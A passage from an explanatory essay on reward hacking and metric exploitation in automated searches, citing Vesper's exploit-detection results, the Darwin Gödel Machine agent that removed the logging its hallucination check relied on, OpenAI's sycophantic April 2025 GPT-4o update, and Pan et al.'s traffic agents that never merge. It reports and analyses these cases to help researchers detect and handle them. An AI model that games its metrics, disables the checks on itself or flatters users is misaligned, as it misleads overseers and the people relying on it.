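| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model, the best score from searches that used detection was the same as without it in one comparison and lower in the other three. These figures don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that detection improved results with that model. Detection also used part of the budget, so searches with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

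The searches that lacked a second agent were not ruined, even though the exploits could still be chosen as parents. This may be because Vesper divides its candidates into five populations and takes 30 percent of parents from the lower-scoring 80 percent. The exploits may also have appeared late. Two runs per condition on one task are too few to show that detection is unnecessary, especially since few tasks have a mathematical limit that exposes an exploit without further checks. On a task scored by a judge, for example, a rating of 95 out of 100 could be real.

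The results are a good argument against ending a search at the first exploit. At a rate of 7.8 percent, the first exploit would appear after about 13 candidates if exploits were spread evenly through the search. The searches in that condition averaged 338 candidates and found a packing slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.6358. Stopping at the first exploit would have cut nearly all of that search to avoid candidates that Vesper could set aside.

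Agents in another system could disable the check on their own behaviour. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let coding agents rewrite their own code and kept an archive of the resulting versions. In one experiment, the score depended on a check for hallucinations, meaning things an agent made up. Version 114 scored highly by removing the logging that the check relied on, so the unchanged check had nothing to find. Exploits of this kind were more frequent when the researchers did not hide the checks.

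Version 96 had reached a score of 1.67 without the exploit. If the versions are numbered in order, stopping before version 114 would have avoided the exploit, but no one could have known from a rising score to stop there. Stopping is also unnecessary, because every version in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. Researchers who find an exploit can remove that branch and continue from a version without it, such as 96. They would also need to move the logging out of the agents' reach.

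### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

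OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The trial measured signals such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. It therefore shared a weakness with the new reward, since someone who gives a thumbs-up to flattery in the training data would probably do the same in a trial. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one specifically for sycophancy.

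Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive metrics despite these doubts. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning to the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

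OpenAI's account has no measurements of sycophancy over the course of training, so we can't tell whether stopping training earlier would have produced a better model. If a combination of changes caused the problem, stopping sooner might only have made it milder. Delaying the launch would certainly have helped, and having an older version to go back to did help.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns, even when trials with users look good. That seems right for a change that reaches so many people, but it will sometimes block a good update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had doubts about the others. If testers had doubts about every update, their doubts in April were weaker evidence than they appear in hindsight.

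### Sudden drops in more capable systems

Researchers worried about abrupt failures before language models ran these searches. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. With five of the rewards, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sharp and came with a change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

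In one traffic simulation, agents controlled cars joining a highway. They were meant to shorten the average commute but were rewarded for average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars at the end of the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered the stuck ones, but it made the average commute much longer.

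The phase transitions appeared when Pan and colleagues compared separately trained agents of different sizes, so they are better evidence about the effect of replacing a model than about whether a single search can suddenly collapse if run for one more round. In the Atari game, they varied the length of training instead, and the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell. A stopping rule could in principle handle that pattern. Pan and colleagues also tested several ways to detect a bad agent by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one, and each method did little better than chance on at least one task.

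More recent evidence on capability is mixed. Vesper's second agent flagged many candidates from the stronger model and none from the weaker one. The weaker model did the flagging too, so it could have missed some, but searches using that model never recorded an impossible score either. The experiments with a gold standard also gave conflicting results on whether larger models peak sooner. A team that upgrades the model in its search should at least recheck the metric before resuming, because the new model may find exploits that the old one didn't.

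### Whether to discard, repair or stop

Almost all the reported exploits in automated searches came from a single edit or candidate. This doesn't show that most failures are sudden, because striking failures are more likely to be reported. A program that redefines length is memorable, while a support assistant that becomes slightly more long-winded every week may never be noticed. Wahi warns against inferring how common each failure is from the ones he happened to see. In a later paper, he adds that his cases show exploitation and lost capability but don't trace a full curve of true quality.

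Most of these reports also come from people with a stake in what they describe. Wahi and the Vesper team were presenting their own safeguards, Google DeepMind was studying its own product, and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake. Published measurements help readers check such accounts. Vesper's scores, for example, contradict the claim that detection improved them.

Sudden exploits are compatible with the smooth curves in controlled experiments. In the earlier calculation with rare exploits, the decline looks gradual because it is averaged over many hypothetical searches. In any single search, the winner's true value drops from about 3 to −5 in one step when the search draws an exploit. A team watching that search would see no decline before the drop. It could then return to the last non-exploit winner if it had saved a copy.

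The first step after a sudden exploit is to discard the candidate, but that is rarely enough. Suppose a search tries 300 candidates, 8 percent are exploits that outscore every legitimate candidate, and a reviewing agent catches 90 percent of the exploits. On average, about 2.4 exploits will get through. If the reviewer's misses are independent, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one gets through, and the search will then return an exploit. If the reviewer caught 99 percent, the chance would still be 21 percent.

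A final check by experts would fix most of the problem with little work. They could start with the highest-scoring candidate and work down until they find one that doesn't exploit the metric. In this example, they would examine between three and four candidates on average. But if the exploits that got through also served as parents, the search may have used much of its budget refining them, and the best candidate that doesn't exploit the metric will be worse than it could have been.

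Repairing the metric can stop a whole class of exploits at once. Making the evaluation software report an error instead of filling in a 3 would have prevented every exploit that relied on missing ratings. If the team has saved its candidates, it can also rescore them with the repaired metric and resume from whichever now scores highest. The metric may need further repairs, though, because the search can adapt to the repaired version, which Wahi distinguishes from adapting to a fixed evaluator. Each new version of the metric therefore needs a short trial run and a check of the top candidates.

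Slow failures are harder to deal with this way. If a hundred edits each make the answers slightly more flattering, no single candidate contains the whole exploit, and an expert who compares neighbouring versions may see no difference. The team would have to compare versions many rounds apart, return to the best one and stop there until it has a better metric. The GPT-4o update was somewhat like this, because each change had looked like an improvement on its own and the harm became obvious only when people used the changes together.
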